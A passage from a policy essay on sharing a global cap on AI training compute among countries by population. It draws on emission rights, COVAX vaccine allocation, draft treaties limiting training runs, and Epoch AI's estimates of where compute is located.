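That is about $63 each for 8.3 billion people. The real figure could be far higher or lower, depending on how tight the cap was. A cap set above the amount of compute people wanted to use would produce no rent.

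The rent might not last, either. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models how the rent changes as technology improves. In one simulation, the stock of compute and the demand for AI output are both fixed. Better technology then produces the same output with less effort, and the rent falls from about 64 units to almost nothing. In another, a hard limit on output continues to bind, and the rent rises from about 446 units to 607. The units are synthetic, so only the directions matter. A cap on chips limits an input rather than output, and better algorithms get more out of each chip every year, so the rent would persist only if demand for AI kept growing fast enough to use up the gains.

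### Are permissions like emission rights?

The common-resource argument applies only to goods that nobody made. Permissions fit that description much better than chips do, because no company designed or manufactured them. Permissions are worth money only because engineers built chips worth running, but that doesn't give chipmakers a special claim to them. Carbon permits are likewise worth money only because engineers built furnaces and aircraft, and this gives Boeing no special claim to the atmosphere. In the example, once the industry has adjusted to the cap, suppliers still receive the full $2 that an hour of compute costs them.

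A better objection is that governments create the permissions by agreeing to the treaty. Cities create scarcity rent whenever they limit the number of taxis, and nobody thinks each resident should get an equal fraction of a taxi licence. But a city can sell the licences and spend the money on its residents. No world treasury exists to do this for a global cap, so the parties have to divide either the permissions or the proceeds. None of them created the permissions alone or owned them beforehand, so equality is again the default until somebody shows a stronger claim.

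Whether permissions are a shared good is harder to assess. They resemble one in that one country's use of the cap leaves less for the rest, and the cap lies in nobody's territory. But emission rights draw on something physical that people share, the planet's capacity to absorb carbon. The nearest equivalent for compute is the amount of danger the world is willing to accept. Everyone is exposed to that danger, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that developers may owe compensation to people they put at risk. If so, an equal payment to everyone would make some sense.

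The comparison is loose, though, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, while the danger from a chip depends on what it is used for. Ten thousand chips translating leaflets use up as much of the example cap as ten thousand chips in a frontier training run. A country could therefore stay well within its share and still impose much more risk than a country that exceeded its share.

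Permissions fail the test of universal need because hardly anybody needs to train a model. A defender can correctly answer that everyone has a use for the money that permissions bring in, but this supports an equal share of the proceeds rather than of the permissions themselves. Caney's isolation objection applies in full to that argument because it is about money.

Song's model illustrates the risk of ignoring what else people have. When the people who owned most of a scarce asset were also the richest in other respects, dividing the asset equally reduced inequality of access from 0.23 to 0.12 on the Gini index, where zero means complete equality. When the owners were just poor enough in other ways that everyone started with equal access, the same reform raised the index from zero to 0.12. The world's compute is mostly in rich countries, so the first case is probably closer to reality.

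### Owners who have already bought chips

A company that spent a billion dollars on chips before the treaty would object that it bought them to use them. A cap might let the company keep the chips but not use them, which would take away most of what made the purchase worthwhile. Pointing out that nobody owned the permissions before the treaty doesn't answer this objection, because nobody needed them then.

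In the example, the loss could be larger than it first appears. Nine chips were in use, and the treaty allows only six to run. The owners have already paid for all nine, so any of them would rather rent out a chip for slightly more than the $0.50 hourly running cost than leave it idle. They will therefore bid the price of a permission up to nearly $4.50 an hour. At that price, even the owners of the six working chips fail to recover the $1.50 an hour they spent on the hardware. The owners lose $13.50 an hour across the nine chips, and the six permissions are worth $27 an hour, well above the $18 of rent the permissions would earn once the surplus chips had worn out.

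Owning chips doesn't by itself entitle the owner to permission to train with them. Furendal notes that ownership has never included a right to every use. Safety laws, for example, stop factory owners from putting workers on particularly dangerous machines, even ones they own. If governments impose a cap because large-scale training is dangerous, they can likewise argue that owning chips doesn't include a right to use them for it. How much compensation they owe chip owners is a separate question, and the answer probably depends on whether the owners could have foreseen the cap when they bought the chips. A company that ordered chips after treaty negotiations began would have a weaker claim than one that bought them years earlier.

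If the owners are owed full compensation, it takes $13.50 of the $27 in the example and leaves the other half to divide among people. The owners' objection can therefore justify repaying their loss, but not giving them all of the permissions, which would pay them twice that amount. Their claim also weakens as chips wear out and newer ones replace them. A treaty could respect the claim by moving gradually to equal shares, as Aubrey Meyer proposed for emissions.

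The real figures could be less favorable. If the cap were strict enough to idle most of the world's chips, compensation might use up nearly all of the rent, at least at first. A cap close to the existing stock would idle few chips, so the losses would be smaller. Governments that want rent left over to share would do well to agree on a cap before companies buy many more chips.

### From persons to states

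Each of these arguments supports a claim held by individuals, but the formula gives entitlements to nations. There are fairly strong practical reasons for this. Governments sign treaties, and only they can send inspectors into the data centres on their territory. An individual share would also be only a few minutes a day on one chip, which is useless for training unless people pool it.

This also has some support in theory. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report a common view that a person's own state has the first duty to fulfil their human rights, and that other countries or companies step in when it fails. They also accept that benefits may reach people indirectly, such as through public services, as long as each person can actually enjoy them. A government would then hold its entitlement for its people, roughly as a trustee holds money for a child.

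A country of ten million with no data centres could lease its whole entitlement to foreign companies. At the hypothetical rent of $3 an hour, it would earn about $630 million a year. If the government spent the money on clinics instead of handing it out, citizens would arguably still receive the benefit. Norway does something similar with its oil revenue. Weeks describes a state fund worth about $2 trillion that pays for public services under rules set by parliament, without sending cheques to individual citizens.

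If the ruling family takes the money instead, it has taken $63 a year from every citizen. Oil is a precedent, because international practice lets whoever controls a country sell its natural resources. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list this "resource privilege" among the rules that keep the world economy unjust. A compute entitlement could be even easier to misuse, because leasing it would take only a signature, whereas producing oil takes wells and workers. Since shares are proportional to population, the rulers of the most populous countries could take the most.

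If a ruler leases out a country's compute entitlement and keeps the proceeds, what other countries should do depends on who holds the claim. If citizens hold it, a foreign company that knowingly leases from the ruler is dealing in stolen goods. The treaty could require the money to go into a trust until the country had a government that would pass it on to citizens. Suspending the entitlement would be worse, because citizens who had already lost the proceeds would lose the entitlement too. If states hold the claim, what they do with the money is mostly their own business. But then it's unclear why population should determine the shares, since states are usually equal in law whatever their size.

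A direct allowance, like the one Altman described, would bypass governments. Each person on Earth would have an account and receive either compute or the rent from it. The treaty's administrators would first have to make sure that nobody had two accounts. Another of Altman's projects, Worldcoin, shows how hard this could be. It scans people's irises to give them access to a digital currency. TechSpot reported in 2024 that Spain, France and Portugal had temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and that Kenya had told it to stop operating. People without internet access would also have trouble using an account.

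Most people who received an allowance would probably sell it. As Weeks remarks, nobody can pay rent with compute. Song finds that cash leaves recipients at least as well off as compute of equal value that they can't resell, unless there is a special reason to steer their choices. Handing out compute makes sense mainly when the aim is to guarantee that everyone uses a minimum amount. The buyers of these allowances would be companies with data centres, many of which already run the chips. A direct allowance would therefore pay people a dividend but largely leave the market to determine how compute is used within the cap. A government with a national entitlement could instead use it to train a model in a language that no company found profitable.

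The right to resell also needs a limit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a similar scheme, universal basic capital, in which everyone gets a share of the income from capital. It warns that the scheme would lose its effect on inequality if individuals could transfer or accumulate these holdings. A poor person might sell a lifetime's income for a small sum in a bad year, and after a generation the wealthy would own most of the shares again. Altman's proposal can avoid this if people may sell each year's compute but not the right to receive future years' compute. The same limit would be useful for national entitlements, because a ruler who could lease out only one year's compute at a time couldn't sell the shares of later governments.

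## COVAX and the sharing of vaccine doses by population

From 2020 to 2023, during the Covid-19 pandemic, an international programme called COVAX bought vaccine doses and divided them among its member countries by population. Companies had made the doses and could sell them to anyone, so COVAX could not justify equal shares by arguing that nobody had made them. Its founders had other reasons for equal shares, and its record shows how such shares worked while doses were also on open sale.

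Three organisations ran COVAX: the World Health Organization (WHO); Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries; and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Members would pool their money, back many experimental vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and share the successful ones. Richer members paid for their own doses, and donors paid for poorer members' doses. The plan WHO (2020) published in September aimed to deliver at least two billion doses by the end of 2021.

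### The allocation rule

The plan divided doses among countries in three steps.

1. Each country receives enough to vaccinate 3 percent of its people. In most countries this would cover front-line health and care workers.
2. Further deliveries raise coverage everywhere at the same pace until each country can vaccinate 20 percent. WHO expected this to cover most people over 65 and most younger people with dangerous medical conditions.
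3. Beyond 20 percent, if doses are still very scarce, countries at higher risk receive theirs faster.

A country of ten million would therefore first get enough vaccine for 300,000 people, then more in stages until it had enough for two million. With a two-dose vaccine, covering two million people takes four million doses.

For the third step, WHO proposed measuring risk by threat, mainly how fast the virus was spreading, and vulnerability, meaning weak health services or full hospitals. Need would still have had a modest role. *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* (2020), a guide for member countries, explains that risk would change only the speed of delivery. Every country would eventually get all the doses it had requested, and low-risk countries would wait only weeks longer.

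There were some exceptions. A country could ask for less than 20 percent. If it wasn't ready to use its doses, other countries could take them and it would catch up later. COVAX also planned to hold back 5 percent of its supply for refugees and other people whom national programmes might miss.

WHO used population as a rough proxy for need, though it knew that the proportion of vulnerable people varied between countries. Its working group on ethics had listed division by population as one of several arguably fair options. But the group's first priority was ending the pandemic, and its second was protecting those at greatest risk of serious illness. So WHO, unlike defenders of equal emission rights, never treated an equal share as something each country had a right to.

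### The case for equal shares

WHO argued for sharing doses by population mainly because nobody knew in September 2020 when a vaccine would arrive or where the virus would be spreading by then. People also have to be vaccinated before they are exposed to the virus, so doses sent to a country after an outbreak begins may come too late. A fixed percentage let governments and manufacturers plan, and WHO hoped that the promise of a sizeable number of doses would persuade many countries to join.

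Equal shares are also hard to dispute, because anyone can check a population figure. And rich countries might have stayed out of a scheme that sent most of the early doses elsewhere. Herzog, Norheim and colleagues (2021), in *Covax must go beyond proportional allocation of covid vaccines*, quote WHO's chief scientist, who warned that with a very idealistic model "you may be left with nothing".

Some modelling also supported allocating doses by population. Herzog and colleagues, who oppose the rule, cite a model in which sharing the first two billion doses this way prevented nearly twice as many deaths as letting the fifty richest countries keep them all. This is weak support, since almost any sharing would do better than hoarding. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* gives stronger support, concluding that for a supply of two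 billion doses in 2021, division by population was both efficient and equitable.

### The Fair Priority Model

The best-known criticism came from the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and eighteen co-authors in *Science* (Emanuel, Persad et al., 2020). They argue that equal concern for people means responding to their different needs, and that treating countries in different situations identically fails to do this. Two countries with the same population can suffer very different numbers of deaths. Emanuel and his co-authors also note that nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population, because some countries have far more HIV than others.

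Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, would send each dose where it prevents the most serious harm, in three phases. Phase 1 aims to prevent early deaths, measured by the years of life a dose saves relative to the longest life expectancy in the world. If that standard gives a 40-year-old 48 more years and an 80-year-old 11, preventing one death at 40 counts for more than preventing four at 80. A 40-year-old counts the same in Malawi as in Japan. Phase 2 adds poverty and lost national income, and Phase 3 gives priority to countries where the virus is spreading fastest.

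Herzog and colleagues, all four of whom also signed the *Science* article, note that under equal shares COVAX would send doses to New Zealand and Taiwan at the same rate as to countries with thousands of deaths. New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths and Taiwan seven.

*Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* objects to dividing doses among territories first and among people afterwards. This can treat people with the same need differently because of where they live. In a hypothetical case, two countries have ten million people each, and each gets enough doses to vaccinate two million. The country with the older population has 2.5 million people at high risk, so half a million of them have to wait. The younger country has only 800,000 people at high risk, so it vaccinates 1.2 million people at low risk before that half million.

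But correcting this by counting vulnerable people would send more doses to countries with many old people, which tend to be rich, so Emanuel and colleagues reject that version. Counting years of life instead shifts priority back towards poorer countries. The allocation therefore depends heavily on the measure, which is disputed. *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* notes that saving lives would favour countries with older populations, while saving livelihoods would favour those where the pandemic threatened to push the most people into poverty. *Combatting Covid-19* calls the Fair Priority Model unethically selective because it ranks some people's deaths as worse than others'.

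Emanuel and colleagues reply that population is easy to measure but doesn't reflect what matters morally. They are right that need is the better principle for vaccines. But nearly two hundred governments would have had to accept one definition of need during an emergency, and population was a simpler rule to agree on.

### Doses promised and delivered

In 2021, COVAX delivered less than half the doses it had targeted. Paton's *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target* (2021) reports that in September it cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses. Press Herald's *Covax facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022) puts deliveries at roughly 910 million by December 30, a third of them in the last month. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* gives 957 million for the year, less than a tenth of the doses people had received worldwide.

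One cause was dependence on a single supplier, the Serum Institute of India, from which COVAX expected as many as a billion doses. The Indian government blocked vaccine exports from April 2021, during a severe wave of infections, until November. According to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*, African countries received 18.2 million of the 66 million COVAX doses they had expected in the first half of 2021.

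Purchases by rich countries did more damage. COVAX also let its members buy directly from manufacturers, and many began doing so before it was running. *A new definition for global bioethics* cites an analysis in which high-income countries, with 14 percent of the world's people, reserved more than half of the doses. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* describes rich countries' approach to COVAX as half in and half out. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Italy and Sweden pledged about $960 million towards doses for poorer countries, but stated only a non-binding intention to take part themselves.

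This counts against the claim that equal shares would bring rich countries in. Herzog and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that enough vaccine for 20 percent of the population was too little to attract a government that could buy far more on its own. About 190 countries were involved, and equal shares may have helped to get their signatures, but they didn't get rich countries to rely on the scheme.

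COVAX's own allocation group wrote in WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021) that rich nations had largely bypassed COVAX and that manufacturers had not delivered the doses their contracts with it required. Donors made up some of the shortfall, but they often earmarked their doses for particular countries, which left the group fewer to allocate.

Caney's isolation objection to equal emission rights is that it makes little sense to share one good equally while ignoring what else people have. The objection fits COVAX closely. COVAX shared doses by population until countries had enough for 20 percent of their people, regardless of how many doses they had bought elsewhere. Its contracts reserved about a fifth of its 2021 doses for high-income countries, many of which already had plenty. By December 2021 the allocation group had given up equal shares of COVAX's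 doses and was sending its limited supply, where it could, to countries with low vaccination rates, to make total vaccination less unequal.

COVAX did better over its whole life. Sim (2023), in *COVAX Update*, a presentation to Gavi's board shortly before the programme closed, reports that COVAX had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries by October 2023, about 89 percent of them to lower-income members. This almost met the original target, but nearly two years late and after the emergency had ended. Sim also cites an estimate that COVAX doses had prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries by the end of 2022.

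### Doses that countries could not use

Some countries received doses they couldn't use in time. The Democratic Republic of the Congo got 1.7 million from COVAX in early March 2021. The government delayed vaccination after several European countries suspended the same vaccine, made by AstraZeneca, over rare blood clots. Vaccination began on April 19. Devex's *DRC to return 1.3M COVAX vaccine doses before expiry* reported soon afterwards that health workers had given only about 1,000 doses. The country gave up 1.3 million doses that would have expired in June. WHO's regional director for Africa suggested that public mistrust and gaps in the health system led to the decision. In one survey, only 59 percent of Congolese respondents were willing to be vaccinated, compared with 94 percent in Ethiopia.

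Those doses went to other African countries instead of being wasted. A plane from Angola collected almost half a million, and Ghana, Togo, Madagascar and the Central African Republic were to receive others, according to SABC News' *Congo starts re-deployment of expiring COVID-19 vaccines to other African countries*. The allocation rule was meant to work roughly this way when a country wasn't ready.

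Malawi is a more misleading example, because late delivery and confusing advice were more to blame for its wasted doses than its clinics were. In May 2021 its health minister publicly burned nearly 20,000 expired doses. AP's *Malawi destroys 20,000 expired doses of AstraZeneca vaccine* reports that they came from the African Union, in a shipment of 102,000 that arrived 18 days before its expiry date, and that Malawi had used all the rest. Health Policy Watch's *Malawi burns 20,000 COVID-19 vaccines* adds that the manufacturer had approved three more months of shelf life, but officials had already taken the doses out of the refrigerators.

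Late delivery became a general problem as donations grew. Reuters' *Poor states refuse to accept 100M near expiry COVID-19 jabs* (2022) reported that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million COVAX doses in December 2021 alone, mainly because the doses were about to expire. Some countries also lacked refrigerators, and COVAX's spending on storage had fallen months behind. More than thirty poorer countries had used fewer than half of the doses they had received. But Gavi's *Lower-income countries are letting far fewer COVID-19 vaccine doses expire* found that richer countries had let many more go to waste.

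### From doses to compute

Vaccines suit division by population much better than compute does. Each person needs about the same amount, one course, and gains nothing from a thousand. A country's need therefore rises roughly with its population, even if some people need their doses sooner. Emanuel and colleagues suggested that a government should stop keeping vaccine for its own citizens once it has enough to stop the virus spreading at home and others could use the rest to prevent serious harm. Nobody has identified a similar threshold for compute, and a laboratory with a million chips can usually put another million to use.

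The vaccine shortage was also temporary. WHO meant its rule to last only until production caught up with demand, so a country that got too little at first would get more later. A compute cap creates a shortage on purpose, so a country whose equal share was too small would have to wait for governments to raise the cap or for someone to sell it more compute.

Another difference is that a dose can be given to only one person, although it can also protect others by slowing the spread of disease. A trained model can be copied for any number of users. Under the example cap, a country of one million people could train a model with 10^24 FLOP in about five days. Ten such countries together could train one with 10^25 FLOP in the same time, and all ten could use it. Pooling ten countries' vaccine doses would not produce a stronger vaccine. Equal shares of doses can give countries roughly equal protection,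 but the benefits of equal shares of compute depend heavily on who may use the trained models.

A treaty capping compute would have only part of COVAX's problem with outside sales. A country that bought vaccine outside COVAX broke no rule, but a country that ran more chips than its entitlement allowed would violate the treaty. If the countries with the most chips joined, a binding cap would therefore control the total, which COVAX could not do. If they stayed out, the members would be dividing only what was left, as COVAX did.

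Even a binding cap wouldn't make anyone sell chips to a poor country. COVAX had signed contracts and still waited while manufacturers served other customers. A compute entitlement would be weaker than a contract, because it would oblige nobody to supply the chips. The chips would also be of little use to a country without the means to run them, as the Congolese doses were without the means to administer them.

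At a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Fabro Steibel, who directs a Brazilian technology institute, proposed a buyers' alliance that he called a "Gavi for AI". Countries would pool their money to buy scarce computing power. One group would manage the funds, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official on the panel, argued that countries bargain better together than alone. The proposal includes no cap and no rule for dividing the computing power, so the alliance could divide it by population. The alliance would need its money early. COVAX struggled to raise funds in 2020, and by the time it could place large orders, national governments were ahead of it in the queue.

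## A draft treaty on AI training, with national shares added

Any compute cap would need a treaty, and researchers have drafted several that limit AI training. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the most detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They accept that governments lack the political will to adopt such a treaty today. None of the draft's fifteen articles gives nations a share of compute, so a scheme of equal shares would have to add one that does.

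### What the draft would limit

The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code and data, use only approved techniques and wait for permission. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could also use up to 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further.

These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The researchers set them low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because better methods get more out of the same compute each year. To slow those improvements, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips.

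The draft treaty would also require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a facility that its government has declared. Inspectors there would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them, for example to run existing models.

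The United States and China would lead the treaty as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts only when all its members agree. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, anywhere in the world. Other countries in the treaty could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore their suggestions and pass its own amendments without their consent.

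The researchers defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and they expect that the Council could add members. But the arrangement would protect population shares poorly, because the United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people and could rewrite every other country's share. A treaty with national shares would need a separate rule for changing those shares, such as requiring the consent of countries that hold most of them.

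### Limits in other proposals

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposes the same ban at 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, more than any existing model had used when the essay appeared. Aguirre would also limit how fast any one model may run, to roughly the full rated speed of 100,000 H100s. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give 10^25 FLOP as an example ceiling and suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly.

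| Proposal | Upper limit | Oversight begins at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 FLOP per training run | 10^22 FLOP |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP per AI system | 10^21 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP per model, and 10^20 FLOP/s in operation | 10^25 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None fixed; 10^25 FLOP as an example | None fixed |

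The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the proposals count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, for instance, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft counts either 16-bit operations or the actual operations in whatever format the developer chose, whichever number is higher.

None of the four gives nations a share of compute, but all touch on sharing. Miotti devotes an article to it, which commits governments to work in good faith on measures to ensure that the benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". The article names no measures or amounts. It covers benefits rather than compute, so governments might comply by offering poorer countries cheap medical software.

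The draft agreement's preamble expresses a similar wish to preserve access to AI's benefits. The researchers suggest that access to AI infrastructure could encourage countries to join, and in their plan for phasing in the treaty they mention pooled resources for countries that would rather not run their own AI programmes. They do not say how much any country would get.

Aguirre is more concerned with money and ownership. A government could tax AI companies, invest part of the revenue in their stock and pay dividends to its citizens. A footnote raises the more radical idea of a universal fund that all humans would own jointly. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to giving each person an equal claim, although the claim would be to company profits rather than to compute.

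Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to dividing compute itself. They would set a ceiling on the world's output of advanced chips, give each producing country a quota, and limit how many chips each buyer may purchase. One of their models is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets production quotas for controlled drugs based on how much it expects people to need for legitimate purposes. The limit for each buyer would depend mainly on how far regulators trusted the buyer and what the chips were for. They mention "developmental considerations" as another factor in chip exports but don't explain what these would require, and they don't use population as a factor anywhere in the scheme.

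### From a limit on runs to a limit on the total

Apart from those chip quotas, the limits in the table apply to single runs or single models, so they set no total to divide among nations. Nuclear treaties have limited both individual tests and total arsenals, and the draft agreement cites examples of each as precedents. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. National compute shares would also limit each country's total, but in proportion to its population.

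The draft includes an optional limit on how many AI chips the world makes each year. The Executive Council could impose it to stop a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and quickly training a forbidden model. The limit is meant to allow for replacing old chips and modest growth. A limit that allowed only replacement would hold the world's stock steady. If chips last five years, for example, maintaining a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents takes 4 million new ones a year. A full aggregate cap would also require governments to count the existing chips and switch off any above the cap.

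The register of large clusters would supply most of that count. It would miss small sets, because the draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. The researchers estimate that a set this small would need two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned, so the exemption hardly affects a limit on run size, though it matters more for a cap on total compute. A thousand offices with ten H100s each would have 10,000 uncounted chips, the share of about four million people under the example cap. Governments could use sales records to estimate how many such chips each country has and deduct them from its share.

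### Owning, hosting or using chips

If a Norwegian pension fund owns 10,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre and a Kenyan university rents them, the treaty could count them against the share of Norway, Malaysia or Kenya. In a similar case involving banned research, where a company in one country employs someone in another to operate chips in a third, the draft agreement holds all three governments responsible. That works for a ban, but a treaty with national shares has to count each chip only once, or countries would use up their shares before the world reached the cap.

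Counting by ownership would be the weakest choice, because a company can sell its chips to a foreign subsidiary overnight without moving any of them. Counting by location would be the easiest to check. Governments would already have to update the register every 90 days with the location, type and number of chips in each large cluster, so inspectors could add them up. But Malaysia would then use up its share on Kenya's research because it hosts the chips.

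Counting by use would be best for countries without data centres. It would also take more paperwork, because cloud companies would have to establish which country each large customer belonged to. Al Ramiah and colleagues already propose identity checks for these customers, modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. A foreign company might still open an office in Nairobi just to use Kenya's share. This would be less of a problem if the Kenyan government decided who could use the share, because the government could then refuse the company or charge it.

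### Governments or companies

It makes sense for governments to hold the shares, partly because the formula is based on population, which companies don't have. Governments would also be held responsible for violations, and that would be hard to justify if they didn't control their country's total. Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council could call for sanctions against a government that broke the rules, or make it give up AI hardware.

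The chips could stay privately owned. The treaty could let each government decide whether to auction its permissions to companies, reserve some for universities or give them all to a national laboratory.

Even with a national share, Kenya would still need American and Chinese inspectors to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, and the draft doesn't limit their reasons for refusing. Either country could therefore refuse these runs during a trade dispute, which would make Kenya's share nearly useless for training. Governments promised shares would reasonably want a rule that inspectors may refuse a run only on safety grounds.

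### Unused shares

Some governments won't use their whole share, at least at first. Letting them save the remainder would be dangerous. A country of ten million people that saved its annual share of 24,000 H100-equivalents for five years could use 144,000 in the sixth. The world would exceed the cap in any year when enough countries drew on their savings. Making unused permissions expire at the end of each year would prevent this, and would suit the time-limited licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for chips.

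If unused permissions simply expired, a country that couldn't afford to rent chips would get nothing for its share, while everyone else would become slightly safer. It could instead lease the year's permissions to another country. Alternatively, the treaty organisation could lend them out and pass the fee to the country's government, which would spare small countries from having to find customers.

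The treaty would also need a rule for countries that stay out. The draft agreement presumes against selling them any AI chips, so they could make little use of a share. If the treaty divided the cap among members only, and they had half of the world's people, each member would get about 4,800 H100-equivalents per million people instead of 2,400. But every new member would reduce the existing members' shares and give them a reason to keep others out, a serious fault in a treaty that needs nearly every country to join. Dividing the cap by world population avoids this problem and reserves each absent country's share until it joins.

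### Where the chips could stand

About 6,600 people would have a combined share of sixteen H100s, the threshold for a monitored site. Almost every country would therefore need such a site if it hosted its own chips, for a total of at least 190 or so. The draft agreement would let its technical body order governments to gather their chips in fewer places, and it suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours. The number of sites alone is probably manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

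A more worrying possibility is that a government could break the treaty and use its chips for large training runs. A country of 100 million people would be entitled to about 240,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and one of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. The draft would require a departing government to give twelve months' notice and to disable its chips or hand them over, but one that intended to cheat might ignore both requirements. Many more governments would have this option if every country hosted its own share than if a few hosted chips for the rest.

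The researchers mention that governments could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if a member withdrew. This would make people elsewhere safer, but each country would depend on its host for access to its share. The host might cut off access over a dispute unrelated to AI, and governments remember being among the last to get vaccines. A country might reasonably insist on keeping enough chips at home for hospitals and public services, and spread the rest among several hosts.

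### When a share would restrict a country

How much training a share allows depends on how fast the chips work in practice, which is well below their rated speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A run at the draft's limit therefore takes:

10^24 / (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 80 H100s for a year

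Under the example cap there is one H100-equivalent for every 415 people, so 80 H100-equivalents are the share of about 33,000 people. A larger run needs proportionally more chips, and a run that has to finish in three months needs four times as many as one that takes a year.

| Size of run | H100s for a one-year run | People whose shares equal that | People needed for a three-month run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
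| 10^22 FLOP | 0.8 | 330 | 1,300 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 33,000 | 130,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 330,000 | 1.3 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 33 million | 130 million |

The draft agreement assumes a faster speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip, using less precise arithmetic. At that speed, 32 chips could complete the 10^24 run in a year, and a country of about 13,000 people would have a large enough share. Tripling the cap to 60 million would reduce every population figure in the table by two thirds.

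In general, the run-size limit and the share restrict a country's largest run equally when its population is:

(P / C) × L / (F × t)

Here P is world population, C the aggregate cap, L the run-size limit, F the FLOP one chip performs in a year, and t the length of the run in years. A less populous country exhausts its share before it reaches the run-size limit, while a more populous one reaches the limit first.

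If training runs were limited to 10^24 FLOP, nearly every country would reach that limit before it used up its national share. A country needs about 33,000 people for its yearly share to cover one run at the limit, and only a few UN members, such as Tuvalu, Nauru and Palau, have fewer. A country of ten million could train about 300 models at the limit every year. Its share would restrict it only if it wanted to train more than that, or if its people used AI heavily, since the example cap also counts the chips that run models.

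Under the draft's low limit, a national share would mostly be permission to run models, and its value would depend on which models the country could get. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft agreement would leave them in use, but a country would need the owner's agreement to use a model it hadn't trained. Countries whose companies trained large models before the treaty would keep that advantage even if chips were shared equally, except where developers had published the weights. Miotti would remove the advantage by banning the possession and use of every system above the limit, but people would have to give up models they already rely on.

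Most countries have fewer than 33 million people, so their shares of chips would be too small to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, even in a single run that used every chip for a year. The country of ten million could reach only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP this way. To reach the limit in three months, a country would need about 130 million people, and only about a dozen have that many. The others would have to pool their shares or lease more compute, so population would largely determine which governments could train the biggest models on their own.

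## Today's AI compute divided by population

Dividing the cap by population would transfer permission to use compute, mainly from the United States, to nearly every other country. The latest national estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world, where almost four in five people live, has the remaining 18 percent.

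If those percentages held for a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, there would be one for every 24 Americans, one for about 700 people in China and one for about 1,800 people elsewhere. Dividing the stock by population would give every country one for every 415 people.

### How Epoch AI traces the chips

The estimate, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, combines customs records with data on China's own chip production. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. Packaging is one of the last steps in making a chip, so most chips cross at least one border afterwards and appear in customs records.

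The estimate measures computing power, and counting chips instead would change the result for China. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, because of export controls and Chinese buyers' greater reliance on slower chips. China has 17 percent of the world's people, so dividing by population would reduce its share very slightly if the treaty counted chips but clearly increase it if the treaty counted H100-equivalents.

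The figures cover chips bought since 2022, not the chips running today, but the difference is probably small. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past year make up about 60 percent of all compute ever sold, so old or worn-out chips hardly affect the total. The American share is rising. In the first half of 2026, the United States acquired 78 percent of the new compute.

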